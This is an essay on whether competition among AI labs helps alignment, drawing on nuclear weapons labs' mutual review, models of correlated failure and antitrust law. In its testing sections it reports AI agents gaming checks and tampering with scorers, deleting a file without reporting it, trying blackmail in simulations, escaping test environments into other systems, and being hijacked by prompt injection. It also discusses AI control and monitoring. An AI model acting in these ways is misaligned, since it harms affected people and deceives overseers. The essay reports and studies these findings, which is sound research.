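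The laboratories were less useful as a check on beliefs that benefited them both. In 1987 several members of Congress asked Livermore to let Ray Kidder, one of its physicists, study whether keeping old warheads reliable required nuclear tests. Livermore's director agreed, but also had Miller and colleagues write their own report. They concluded that the tests were necessary. Kidder disagreed in *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, finding good reason for confidence even in newly remade warheads that nobody had tested.

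The two sides disagreed about the record. Miller and colleagues wrote that testing had identified the problem in three quarters of the designs that later needed nuclear tests. Fetter (1992), in *Reasons for Nuclear Testing*, counted only one case of a nuclear test discovering a problem in a weapon already in service. In the other cases, he argued, the tests assessed problems that people already suspected. He also noted that both laboratories' arguments relied on past uses of testing, which didn't prove that testing had been necessary. Both laboratories had an obvious interest in continuing to test, and the most prominent challenge in this dispute came from a dissenter inside one of them.

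Mutual review became much more important in 1992, when the United States stopped nuclear testing. Los Alamos and Livermore had to use computer simulations that they knew were imperfect to predict how aging warheads would behave. The two labs used different codes and different models of how plutonium behaves under pressure. They had more reason to trust their results when these were similar, and they tried to find out why when they differed.

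In 1996 and 1997, separate teams built around the two laboratories examined the design, test history and inspection records of the W76, another submarine warhead. Officials later replaced this lengthy exercise with smaller reviews. In 2001 the government gave Livermore the job of refurbishing the W80, a cruise missile warhead that Los Alamos had designed. Livermore's engineers had to study the design in detail, and Los Alamos then reviewed their work.

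Since 2008, each laboratory has had a team that assesses the other's warheads with its own models. The team reports privately to the director of the laboratory responsible for the warhead, who considers the team's findings when writing an annual assessment of the weapon. No funding depends on the result. Current and former directors told the National Academies that the process works partly because nobody wins or loses.

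A contest in the 2000s shows how review can go wrong. The two laboratories submitted designs for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new weapon that the government intended to put into service without a nuclear test. Each team criticized the other's design at a large meeting attended by officials who would help choose the winner. The criticism improved both designs, but it also caused lasting resentment because neither team had been able to answer technical objections in private first. Congress canceled the program before either laboratory built a prototype.

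Hafemeister's *How Much Warhead Reliability Is Enough* reports that officials chose Livermore's cautious design, which had a test history, over a more creative Los Alamos design that had none. That was sensible if they couldn't test the winner. But it suggests a limit to what competition can do for alignment, because even if rival labs produce unusual ideas, their customers may choose the most familiar one if no test can show which is best.

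### The National Academies' 2015 study

In a 2013 defense law, Congress ordered the most thorough public examination of this arrangement. It asked how well the weapons laboratories reviewed one another's work, what incentives they had to do so, whether other methods would be better or cheaper, and when review and competition had found or missed problems. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, appointed a committee whose members had the security clearances to see technical details.

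The committee visited Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, which designs the nonnuclear parts of warheads. It questioned managers and staff, partly in classified meetings, and heard about practices in Britain and Russia. Each laboratory estimated that it took part in roughly 800 reviews a year. About half were internal, and the rest involved people from another weapons laboratory or from outside the weapons complex.

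The committee concluded that peer review was healthy and recommended that Los Alamos and Livermore keep independent design teams with different methods. It worried that sharing computer codes and moving staff between the laboratories could make the two too similar. Similarly, if an AI company shared its alignment tools with a competitor, both would benefit from good tools but become more likely to miss the same problem.

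The committee found that design competition was in much worse condition. There had been no full competition for the nuclear part of a warhead since 1992, and soon nobody at the laboratories would have experience of both designing and testing a warhead. The committee recommended new competitions in which teams would build prototypes but not put them into service. Physics Today's *Academies urge new weapons designs* noted that this might raise fears of a new weapons program, as the Reliable Replacement Warhead had.

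The study's examples support independent review more clearly than rivalry. The two laboratories resolved long-standing differences over how to model plutonium by comparing their approaches. But a British reviewer who had never worked on weapons systems found a mathematical error in a safety signal that Sandia's internal reviewers had missed. Someone with experience in nuclear fuel but not weapons suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages. An internal review at Sandia found a way to save more than $1 billion on one program.

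The evidence also has an important weakness, because the laboratories chose many of the speakers and supplied the examples, and the agency that oversees them sponsored the study. The committee had no similar country with a single laboratory to use as a comparison. The study provides persuasive evidence that review by independent experts catches errors, but much less evidence about whether the same money would have bought as much safety in one laboratory with two separate teams.

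### Divided research in wartime Germany

German uranium research during the Second World War shows how dividing research among groups can do harm. Several groups worked on nuclear reactors, and two of them competed for uranium metal and heavy water, which was scarce and came mostly from one plant in Norway. Werner Heisenberg led the better-known of the two, and Kurt Diebner, an army physicist, led the other.

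The rivalry did produce a better design. Heisenberg's group favored plates of uranium, but in 1943 Diebner's experiments showed that cubes worked better. Heisenberg adopted cubes for his last experiment, in early 1945, when his group hung 664 of them in heavy water in a cave at Haigerloch. The reactor came close to a self-sustaining chain reaction but never achieved one.

Historians disagree about how much the division mattered. In *Tracking the journey of a uranium cube* (2019), Miriam Hiebert and Timothy Koeth describe about 400 more cubes associated with Diebner's group. They argue that pooling the uranium would have brought Germany much closer to a working reactor, though Germany would also have needed more heavy water. Mark Walker, in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), gives more weight to the army's decision in early 1942 not to expand the research to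 an industrial scale, after judging that nuclear weapons wouldn't affect the war. Sabotage and bombing in Norway also cut off the heavy water.

Walker's explanation seems stronger for the failure to build a bomb, because even with a working reactor in 1945, Germany would still have been years away from a bomb. Hiebert and Koeth have a good case about the reactor itself. A reactor that is too small can't sustain a chain reaction, so splitting the materials between two reactors could waste both halves.

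Los Alamos and Livermore avoided this because the government could afford to equip both. The leading AI companies also have enough computing power for most alignment experiments, so they resemble the American laboratories more than the German groups. Dividing the research among several companies would do more harm if the decisive experiment needed more computing power than any one of them could spare.

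### What carries over to AI labs

AI labs have the expertise to check one another's work, but they normally see only each other's released models, whereas the weapons reviewers could examine designs, past tests and inspection records.

The weapons laboratories also had a common customer. The military set the requirements, and the government chose between the designs. A laboratory that lost one competition still had a budget and could win the next. Officials sometimes gave the winning design to the losing laboratory to balance the workload. AI companies, by contrast, have millions of customers, few of whom can judge alignment research. A company that admits a flaw may lose sales to the competitor that found it.

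Staff at both weapons laboratories had security clearances, which made it easier for them to be frank with each other. After a failed test, the laboratories shared the results so that they could correct the design. AI companies treat much of this kind of information as proprietary. Legal agreements could let a small team from a rival see it, perhaps with a rule like the one for warheads, under which reviewers report only to the head of the lab that built the system. That rule would make companies more willing to take part, but the public wouldn't learn about a problem that the head of the lab chose to ignore.

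Government ownership may be the hardest feature to copy. Officials could pay for two laboratories, order them to review each other's work and transfer responsibility for a warhead from one to the other. Neither laboratory could put a weapon into service on its own. By contrast, an AI company normally decides when its own model is ready and earns money by releasing it.

Even with all these advantages, the reviewers after 1992 depended on the results of the 1,032 nuclear tests the United States had already carried out, which both laboratories could use to check their simulations. Alignment researchers have plenty of data on how current models behave, but no comparable record for models capable of causing a catastrophe. Two AI labs could use different methods and agree that such a model was safe, yet have no past cases against which to check either method.

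## How different the labs' approaches to alignment are

Los Alamos and Livermore had separate managers and different methods, yet both misjudged how radioactive decay would affect aging warheads. AI labs could also fail together, and the more likely that is, the less it helps to have several of them. If each of *N* labs has probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, but only if their attempts are independent.

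### A model of shared failure

Suppose there is a probability *c* that *N* labs must all succeed or all fail together, perhaps because everything depends on an assumption they all make, and that otherwise they succeed or fail independently. If each lab's chance of success is *p* in both cases, the chance that at least one succeeds is *cp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*).

If five labs each have a 20% chance of a breakthrough and *c* is zero, at least one succeeds 67% of the time. If *c* is 0.5, the chance is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 67%, or about 44%. If *c* is 0.8, it is 29%, not much better than a single lab's 20%.

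The effective number of attempts is the number of fully independent labs that would have the same chance of at least one breakthrough. If that chance is *p*, the effective number is the *n* for which 1 − 0.8^*n* = *p*.

| *c* | Chance that at least one of five labs succeeds | Effective number of attempts | Effective number with unlimited labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 5 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 44% | 2.6 | 4.1 |
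| 0.8 | 29% | 1.6 | 2 |
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 1 |

In every row, an average of one of the five labs succeeds. But when the labs are similar, they tend to succeed together, and a second success is worth much less than the first.

Making labs less alike can therefore help as much as adding more of them. With *c* at 0.5, going from five labs to ten raises the chance of a breakthrough from 44% to 55%. Halving *c* while keeping five labs also raises it to 55%.

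In this model, *c* is also the correlation between any two labs' outcomes. If there had been many alignment breakthroughs, researchers could estimate *c* by counting how often labs succeeded or failed together. There haven't been any, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, namely how similar the labs' methods are and whether their models go wrong in the same ways.

### What each lab is trying to build

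Anthropic wants its models to have a good character. Its *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly for Claude, sets out the values the company hopes Claude will have. It uses words like "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the company says that the document is a crucial part of training and that it thoroughly explains the reasons behind the company's intentions.

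OpenAI puts more weight on carrying out what people want. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, now has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI considers faithfulness to human intent the foundation. A "chain of command" determines which instructions apply when they conflict. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

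These designs could fail in different ways. A model with its own character might act on slightly wrong values over its user's objections. A model that mainly serves human intent might misread that intent, or help someone whose intentions are bad. To guard against the obvious dangers, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight even when Claude disagrees, and OpenAI wants its models to respect safety limits that users can't change.

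The two documents may be getting closer. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, which is also a reason for Anthropic's long explanations. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the revision as an echo of Anthropic's approach. But Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so any convergence this year was probably small.

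The companies differ less in how they use such documents in training. In Anthropic's original method, described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using written principles, and then an AI judge's preferences supply the rewards for further training. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) first trains a model on examples that reason about the company's safety rules, then rewards it according to an AI judge that can see those rules.

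Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese lab, uses a similar method. Its 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 describes how the model compares pairs of its own answers using written criteria, some of which express the values Moonshot wants its assistant to have. Three companies in two countries thus rely on an AI to grade AI answers against a text. If a capable model can learn to score well with such a grader without adopting the values in the text, all three have the same problem.

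Google DeepMind's plans look more distinctive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two lines of defense. The first is to try to train an aligned model, partly through "amplified oversight", in which AIs help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In one version, two AIs debate an answer and point out each other's mistakes. The second is to treat the model as a possible adversary, restricting what it can do and monitoring it, so that a failure in training wouldn't necessarily lead to disaster.

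DeepMind has applied some of this to its products. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers training, safeguards during use and monitoring after launch, and has a separate section on "AI control", which means limiting the harm a misaligned model could do. The other leading companies also monitor their models. The labs differ more in which defenses they emphasize than in which they use.

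### A common ancestry

Much of today's alignment training descends from one paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), whose six authors worked mostly at OpenAI and DeepMind. They showed people pairs of short video clips of an AI's behavior and asked which was better. They then trained a second network to predict the answers and used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach the AI to behave in ways that network scored highly.

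People carry ideas between labs. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown helped found Anthropic after working at OpenAI. Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, where he kept working on how to supervise AIs more capable than people. Paul Christiano left OpenAI and founded a nonprofit. Researchers who change jobs bring useful experience with them, and also their old employer's assumptions about what is worth trying.

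The labs also build the same kind of model and train it in the same way. Most of their neural networks are variants of the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. Shah and colleagues say their plan assumes this way of building AI will continue. That is reasonable for a company that has to make its next model safe, but if the first truly dangerous system worked differently, much of every lab's alignment research could lose its value at once.

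The labs used to differ more clearly on interpretability. Anthropic invested heavily in trying to fully understand its models' internal workings, while DeepMind's team concluded sooner that this was too ambitious. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced DeepMind's shift toward work with more immediate uses. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later, as Lindsey explains. Both teams may well be right, since they were responding to much the same evidence. But two of the best-equipped groups have now stopped giving priority to the more ambitious approach, which might have succeeded after ten years.

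### What tests of the models show

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* seems at first to show that the labs are far apart. Gray Swan, which tests AI systems for safety, measured how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. In one case, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it.

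| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. The margins of error are wide (Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a margin of 1.2% to 7.8%), but not nearly wide enough to explain the whole range of scores.

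However, Google's models alone cover most of that range, and Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A company's basic approach to alignment seldom changes between releases, so much of the variation probably comes from other things, such as model size and how carefully staff removed training tasks that reward cheating.

So labs can get different results from the same ideas. Suppose two labs use the same training method, but one fixes 95% of the tasks that reward cheating and the other fixes half. The second lab's model might cheat ten times as often. But if the method can't stop a very capable model from cheating where nobody will notice, both labs will eventually fail. The table shows how common a failure is at each lab, but *c* depends on whether the labs would fail together.

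The companies rank differently on resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads. IT之家 reports that an attacker given 15 attempts had a 64.7% chance of hijacking Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, the best result. Claude models came close behind Google's. Having different companies be good at different things is useful because it shows the others that a better result is possible. But these differences look more like a difference in priorities than a disagreement about how to align AI.

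Researchers could learn more by checking whether models from different labs cheat in the same scenarios. They could do this now, because Gray Swan publishes its results for each environment. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for factual and reasoning questions, using more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the errors of the larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. This makes it harder to believe that separate companies produce independent models, although wrong answers on an exam are different from misaligned goals.

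Some alignment failures recur across labs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic a series of cybersecurity tests, and all five cheated without being prompted to, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When researchers asked about it afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI considers its counts of cheating a lower bound because its automatic monitor could miss cases.

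In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found the same problem in a wider group. Of 22 models that tried 23 hacking exercises, 21 cheated at least once, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. Cheating accounted for 37% of the apparent successes. Strict warnings reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still cheated, and a warning made four models cheat more often. The labs all reward models for getting results, so it isn't surprising that models from different labs learn to cheat.

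The loss of readable reasoning is more worrying, because the labs depend on that reasoning to notice other failures. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere recommended monitoring the reasoning that models write out, and warned that the opportunity to do so might not last. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from AISI's tests of frontier models that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. If several labs' safety plans rely on readable reasoning, losing it would weaken all of those plans at once.

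The labs may share weaknesses because some problems are so hard that any method would run into them, not because the labs think alike. The labs would still fail together, but encouraging them to try different ideas would help less. Cheating doesn't seem to be one of these problems, given how much the best labs have reduced it on Gray Swan's test.

The labs are probably fairly independent on failures they can measure, since one company can find a better fix and prove that it works. They have far more in common when a breakthrough has to hold in situations nobody can test, because they use the same kind of model, rely on reward and AI graders, and for now depend on readable reasoning. A *c* of at least 0.5 seems reasonable for this harder problem, though nobody has measured it. At that level, five labs with the chances in the example would be worth at most two or three independent labs.

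### Why rivals choose similar methods

Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin showed in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) that firms racing for the same prize tend to choose projects that are too similar. A firm that tries something different makes it more likely that somebody will succeed, but part of the benefit goes to its rivals.

Suppose two labs compete for a prize of $100 million, which they split if both succeed. A familiar method has a 40% chance of working, and if it works for one lab, it works for both. An unusual method has an independent 20% chance. If both labs use the familiar method, each expects to win $20 million, and the problem has a 40% chance of being solved.

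If one lab switches to the unusual method, the chance of a solution rises to 52%. But that lab's expected winnings fall to $16 million, while its rival's rise from $20 million to $36 million because the rival is less likely to have to share. Neither lab will switch unless the unusual method has more than a 25% chance of working, even though any chance would make a solution more likely.

This is compatible with Letina's finding that more intense competition increases variety. Letina compares more competition with less, while Dasgupta and Maskin compare a competitive market with the best possible choice of projects. Competing firms could try a wider range of ideas than a monopoly would and still try too narrow a range.

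Alignment research also differs from a patent race because a company that finds a better method might publish it and gain mostly prestige. That weakens the incentive in Dasgupta and Maskin's model but may not lead labs to try more varied methods, because adapting a rival's published method is often cheaper and less risky than inventing another. Executives also find it harder to justify the failure of an unusual method than of one everybody else uses.

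A sponsor could correct for this by paying more for approaches that differ from existing ones. In the example, it would need to give the lab that switches just over $4 million. A single pooled project wouldn't need such a payment, because the rival's gain would be its own. But its leaders would have to recognize that the unusual method had a 20% chance of working.

### When talking to each other reduces variety

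Labs that publish their results help one another, but they may also lead one another to give up on a good idea too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this possibility with simulated scientists in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007).

The scientists choose between an established method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is slightly better, though they don't know this. Each tests the method they currently think is better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. In some simulations everyone sees every result, while in others the scientists form a ring and each hears from only two neighbors.

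When all the scientists see every result, they agree sooner but are more likely to settle on the worse method. A run of bad luck with the new method can lead them all to drop it, and then nobody collects the results that would correct the mistake. In a ring, the bad results spread slowly, so some scientists are still testing the new method when better results arrive.

Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) gives a real example of researchers abandoning a good idea too early. After a 1954 study of samples from more than a thousand patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, most researchers set aside the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until the 1980s. The idea turned out to be largely correct. Zollman also found that stubbornness among scientists could protect a good idea as well as poor communication could. Combining the two did harm because the scientists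 kept disagreeing long after the evidence was clear.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor challenged Zollman's result in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They ran the model with a much wider range of settings and found that extra communication did harm only when learning was difficult because there were few scientists, each collected little data and the two methods were nearly equal. With more scientists, more data or a bigger difference between the methods, sharing everything didn't reduce the group's accuracy and still saved time. They warned against using the result to recommend less communication in real science.

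Alignment may be a difficult case because there are only a few frontier labs and evidence about whether a method will work on much more capable models is scarce and hard to interpret. But each lab employs many researchers who disagree with one another, so the field has a wider range of views than the number of labs would suggest.

Even if Zollman's effect applies, secrecy is a wasteful way to preserve variety, because labs that hide their results repeat one another's mistakes. It would be better for labs to share results and for some funders to keep supporting a promising method after most people have given up on it. Those funders would have the same effect as a few stubborn scientists in Zollman's model, as long as they eventually stop.

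### Researchers outside the labs

Academics and nonprofits may add more variety than another frontier lab would. In the earlier example with *c* at 0.8, five similar labs have a 29% chance of a breakthrough. Adding a sixth similar lab raises that to 31%. Adding a small outside group instead, with half a lab's chance of success but a fully independent approach, raises it to 37%.

Researchers outside the labs have already changed what the labs do. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023), from the nonprofit Redwood Research, describes ways a developer could safely use a model that might be trying to deceive it. In one, a weaker but more trusted model checks the stronger model's work and sends the most suspicious parts to people. Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, published three years later, has a section on AI control.

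Some outside groups question how the labs build AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without goals of its own. If training agents by reward is the basic mistake, LawZero's approach could succeed where every frontier lab had failed. But companies earn a great deal from agents, so they would have strong reason to keep building them even if Bengio's alternative worked.

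Researchers outside the companies aren't necessarily independent of them. Many nonprofit researchers used to work at the labs or hope to work there later, and a few donors fund much of the work. A university group that studies a Claude model through Anthropic's public service also depends on Anthropic's choices about how to train it.

Access has improved in some ways. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leaders, so academics can examine and retrain systems nearly as capable as those the labs sell. AI agents have also made experiments much cheaper, as Jaffe and Sherburn found. Outsiders can now afford to try many ideas for changing a finished model. But almost none of them can try ideas that require building a frontier model differently from the start, which are the ideas least like what the labs are already doing.

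## How alignment findings pass between competing labs

Before a frontier lab can use another lab's alignment method, it has to hear about the method, become convinced that it works, and fit it into its own training. Adoption can stall at any of these steps.

### From discovery to use

A company that finds a better method can publish it, keep it secret, or describe it without the details that make it work. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, thinks publishing benefits the company that does it. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company known for responsible practices attracts the best staff and competitors copy those practices to keep up. When people join Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice once a few candidates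 have done so.

This is plausible for practices that job candidates can see, such as publishing a constitution. It probably does less to spread the details of a training method, which candidates know little about. The evidence is Amodei's own impression of a strategy he chose, and he accepts that competition also pushes companies toward lower standards.

Some alignment methods also make a product better. Training on human preferences began partly as safety research, but it also turned raw language models into useful chatbots, and every leading lab adopted it within a few years. When a method has commercial value, its inventor has more reason to hide it and rivals have more reason to copy it. When a method only makes a model safer, its inventor has less reason to hide it, but rivals gain little by spending money on it.

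Competition can lead a lab to withhold material that would help alignment research. In 2024 OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model from users and listed competitive advantage among its reasons. A rival could have trained its own model on that text, but outside researchers could also have used it to study how o1 reasoned.

Other labs need to be convinced that a published method works before they adopt it. The company that published it wants to look responsible, and a model can pass an alignment test without being aligned, so a sensible competitor will repeat the experiment on its own models. For example, when Anthropic trained Claude on ethical advice, the evidence came from Claude models, so Google's researchers can't be sure Gemini would respond the same way until they try it. That trial competes with other work for chips.

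Papers also leave out know-how that readers need. The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser in the early 1970s. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reported that nobody he spoke to had built one using written sources alone. The successful teams had all been in personal contact with people who had already built one.

The success of alignment training can depend on details. A team that copied Anthropic's training on ethical advice, but skipped the step of rewriting the answers to fit the constitution, might have concluded that the approach didn't work. Researchers who change employers take their knowledge of such details with them. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, makes these moves easier by refusing to enforce most contracts that bar people from joining a competitor, though it protects trade secrets.

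Differences between training systems add more work. OpenAI would have to adapt Anthropic's method to its own Model Spec, which has a different structure from Claude's constitution. Researchers who build a tool for reading one model's internal activity usually have to retrain it for the next model, even at the same company.

Adopting an alignment finding takes time as well as money. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei, its CEO, called this a very substantial delay given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab can add some methods to a nearly finished model, but a method that changes pretraining has to wait for the next large training run.

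### What a delay costs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one lab discovers a method that would make dangerous systems safe, and that any of the leading labs could build such a system 12 months later. Three rivals need to adopt the method before then. After hearing of it, each takes 3 to 15 months to check the method and build it into a model, with every duration in that range equally likely.

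If the rivals hear on the day of the discovery, each has a (12 − 3)/12, or 75%, chance of finishing in time. If they hear *d* months later, each one's chance falls to (9 − *d*)/12. If the rivals' progress is independent, the chance that all three finish in time is the cube of each one's chance.

| Delay before rivals hear | Chance that one rival adopts in time | Chance that all three do, if independent | Chance that all three do, if they finish together |
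|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 42% | 75% |
| Six weeks | 62.5% | 24% | 62.5% |
| Three months | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Six months | 25% | 1.6% | 25% |

Writing and approving a paper could easily take a company three months, and that delay cuts the chance of full adoption from 42% to 12.5%. Having more labs also lowers the chance, which would be 18% with six independent rivals and no delay.

The last column assumes that the method is equally easy or hard for all three rivals. Labs that train similar models in similar ways are less likely to find a breakthrough, but a method that works for one will probably work for the rest.

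The earlier comparison between one project and several labs assumed a four-in-five chance that all the labs would adopt a breakthrough in time. For that to hold in this example, each independent rival would need about a 93% chance of adopting it, which means hearing of the method a little over 14 months before the deadline. Faster sharing or a later deadline would help. If every lab waited an extra three months before building the dangerous system, a three-month delay in sharing would do no harm. But if one lab waits and another goes ahead on schedule, the deadline stays the same.

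### What the labs share

The leading labs publish a good deal of alignment research, along with safety reports on their major models, and they disclose some failures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments. A company can easily hide a failed training method, unlike an incident that affects outsiders, although another lab's alignment researchers might find the failed method more useful to know about.

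The labs' main shared organization is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum supports outside research through an AI Safety Fund. In March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement for its members to share information about flaws in their models, threats such as unauthorized access, and dangerous capabilities.

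The agreement is mostly for warning other companies about dangers, and warnings are easier to share than methods. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details of how the agreement works, so it is hard to know how useful it has been. By April 2026, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, labs were also using the Forum to share information about adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers. Sharing this information helps protect the members' products, so they had a commercial reason to cooperate, but they were still unsure how much the law allowed them to share.

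In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual external safeguards turned off. They published the results in August.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for problems such as sycophancy, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. It judged the reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to be at least as well aligned as its own. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with harmful requests. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, and all models from both companies sometimes tried blackmail in simulations.

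OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found them slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting request. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules. On difficult factual questions, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

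This was a substantive check by qualified people, and Anthropic publicly acknowledged that a competitor's models did well. But the companies exchanged test results without sharing training methods, so Anthropic learned that o3 was less sycophantic but not how OpenAI had achieved this. Felstead also points out that the tests covered only public models, so any warning came after release.

The companies called the exercise a pilot. Some later steps rely on outsiders instead of rival labs. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have much the same access as employees. They could examine things a rival never sees, such as unreleased models, but confidentiality rules would probably stop them from passing one lab's methods to another.

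### What antitrust law forbids

Lawyers at competing companies have to consider antitrust law before they approve deeper cooperation. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal *per se*, so good intentions are no defense. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against the harm. Both the government and private plaintiffs can sue, and private plaintiffs who win can usually collect three times their losses.

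Felstead thinks that most safety cooperation would probably survive a legal challenge. The risk depends on what the companies agree to do.

| What the labs do | Likely position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| One lab publishes a method or pauses by itself | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Labs test each other's models or share incident reports | Probably lawful under the rule of reason |
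| Labs do joint safety research under a contract | Rule of reason, and they can limit possible damages |
| Labs exchange release dates or pricing plans | Risky, because this could help them collude |
| Labs sign a contract to pause together | Serious risk of being illegal *per se* |
| Labs pause because a law requires it | Lawful |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, passed in 1984 and expanded in 1993, eases antitrust rules for joint research. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a contract for a research venture, and partners who notify the government can limit any damages to a plaintiff's actual losses. Labs could probably use the act to design alignment tests together or compare ways of making models more robust. But it doesn't cover agreements that restrict the sale of a product, so a joint promise to delay a model would fall outside it.

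A promise in OpenAI's charter could raise the same problem. If a safety-conscious project gets close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI says it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Such assistance could be the most complete way for one lab to give its findings to another. Felstead argues that OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but that assisting the rival would require an agreement, which might be an illegal restriction on output.

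### Felstead's proposals

Felstead suggests that Congress amend the research act to allow joint pauses in response to specific dangers, if the process is transparent, temporary and open to review. Congress could also adapt a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. In 2025 the Law Reform Institute drafted a bill that would give similar protection to companies that share information to prevent, investigate or reduce risks from frontier models. Felstead supports the idea. Many alignment findings would presumably qualify.

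The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could help without new legislation. They issued guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. They asked for advice on new guidance in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). Felstead wants any replacement to include a safe harbor for AI safety research, meaning cooperation that the agencies promise not to challenge. The old guidelines had a safe harbor for research ventures that faced at least three independent competitors, but it wouldn't help much if most of the leading labs joined the same venture.

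A lab can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue. The department may say yes, say no or decline to answer, and it can change its mind later. Felstead says that no frontier lab had asked by late 2025, perhaps because an unclear answer would leave the lab worse off.

Other groups have made similar requests. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked the agencies for safe harbors covering AI safety and cybersecurity, and the Mercatus Center submitted a comment urging them to clarify the rules on coordinated safety testing. In *The Prompt*, a U.S. Chamber of Commerce series that puts questions to former antitrust officials and other experts, several contributors began by calling for safe harbors to be restored. The Chamber later used the series to ask about AI safety, as its *Antitrust* page notes. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption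 but welcomed guidance.

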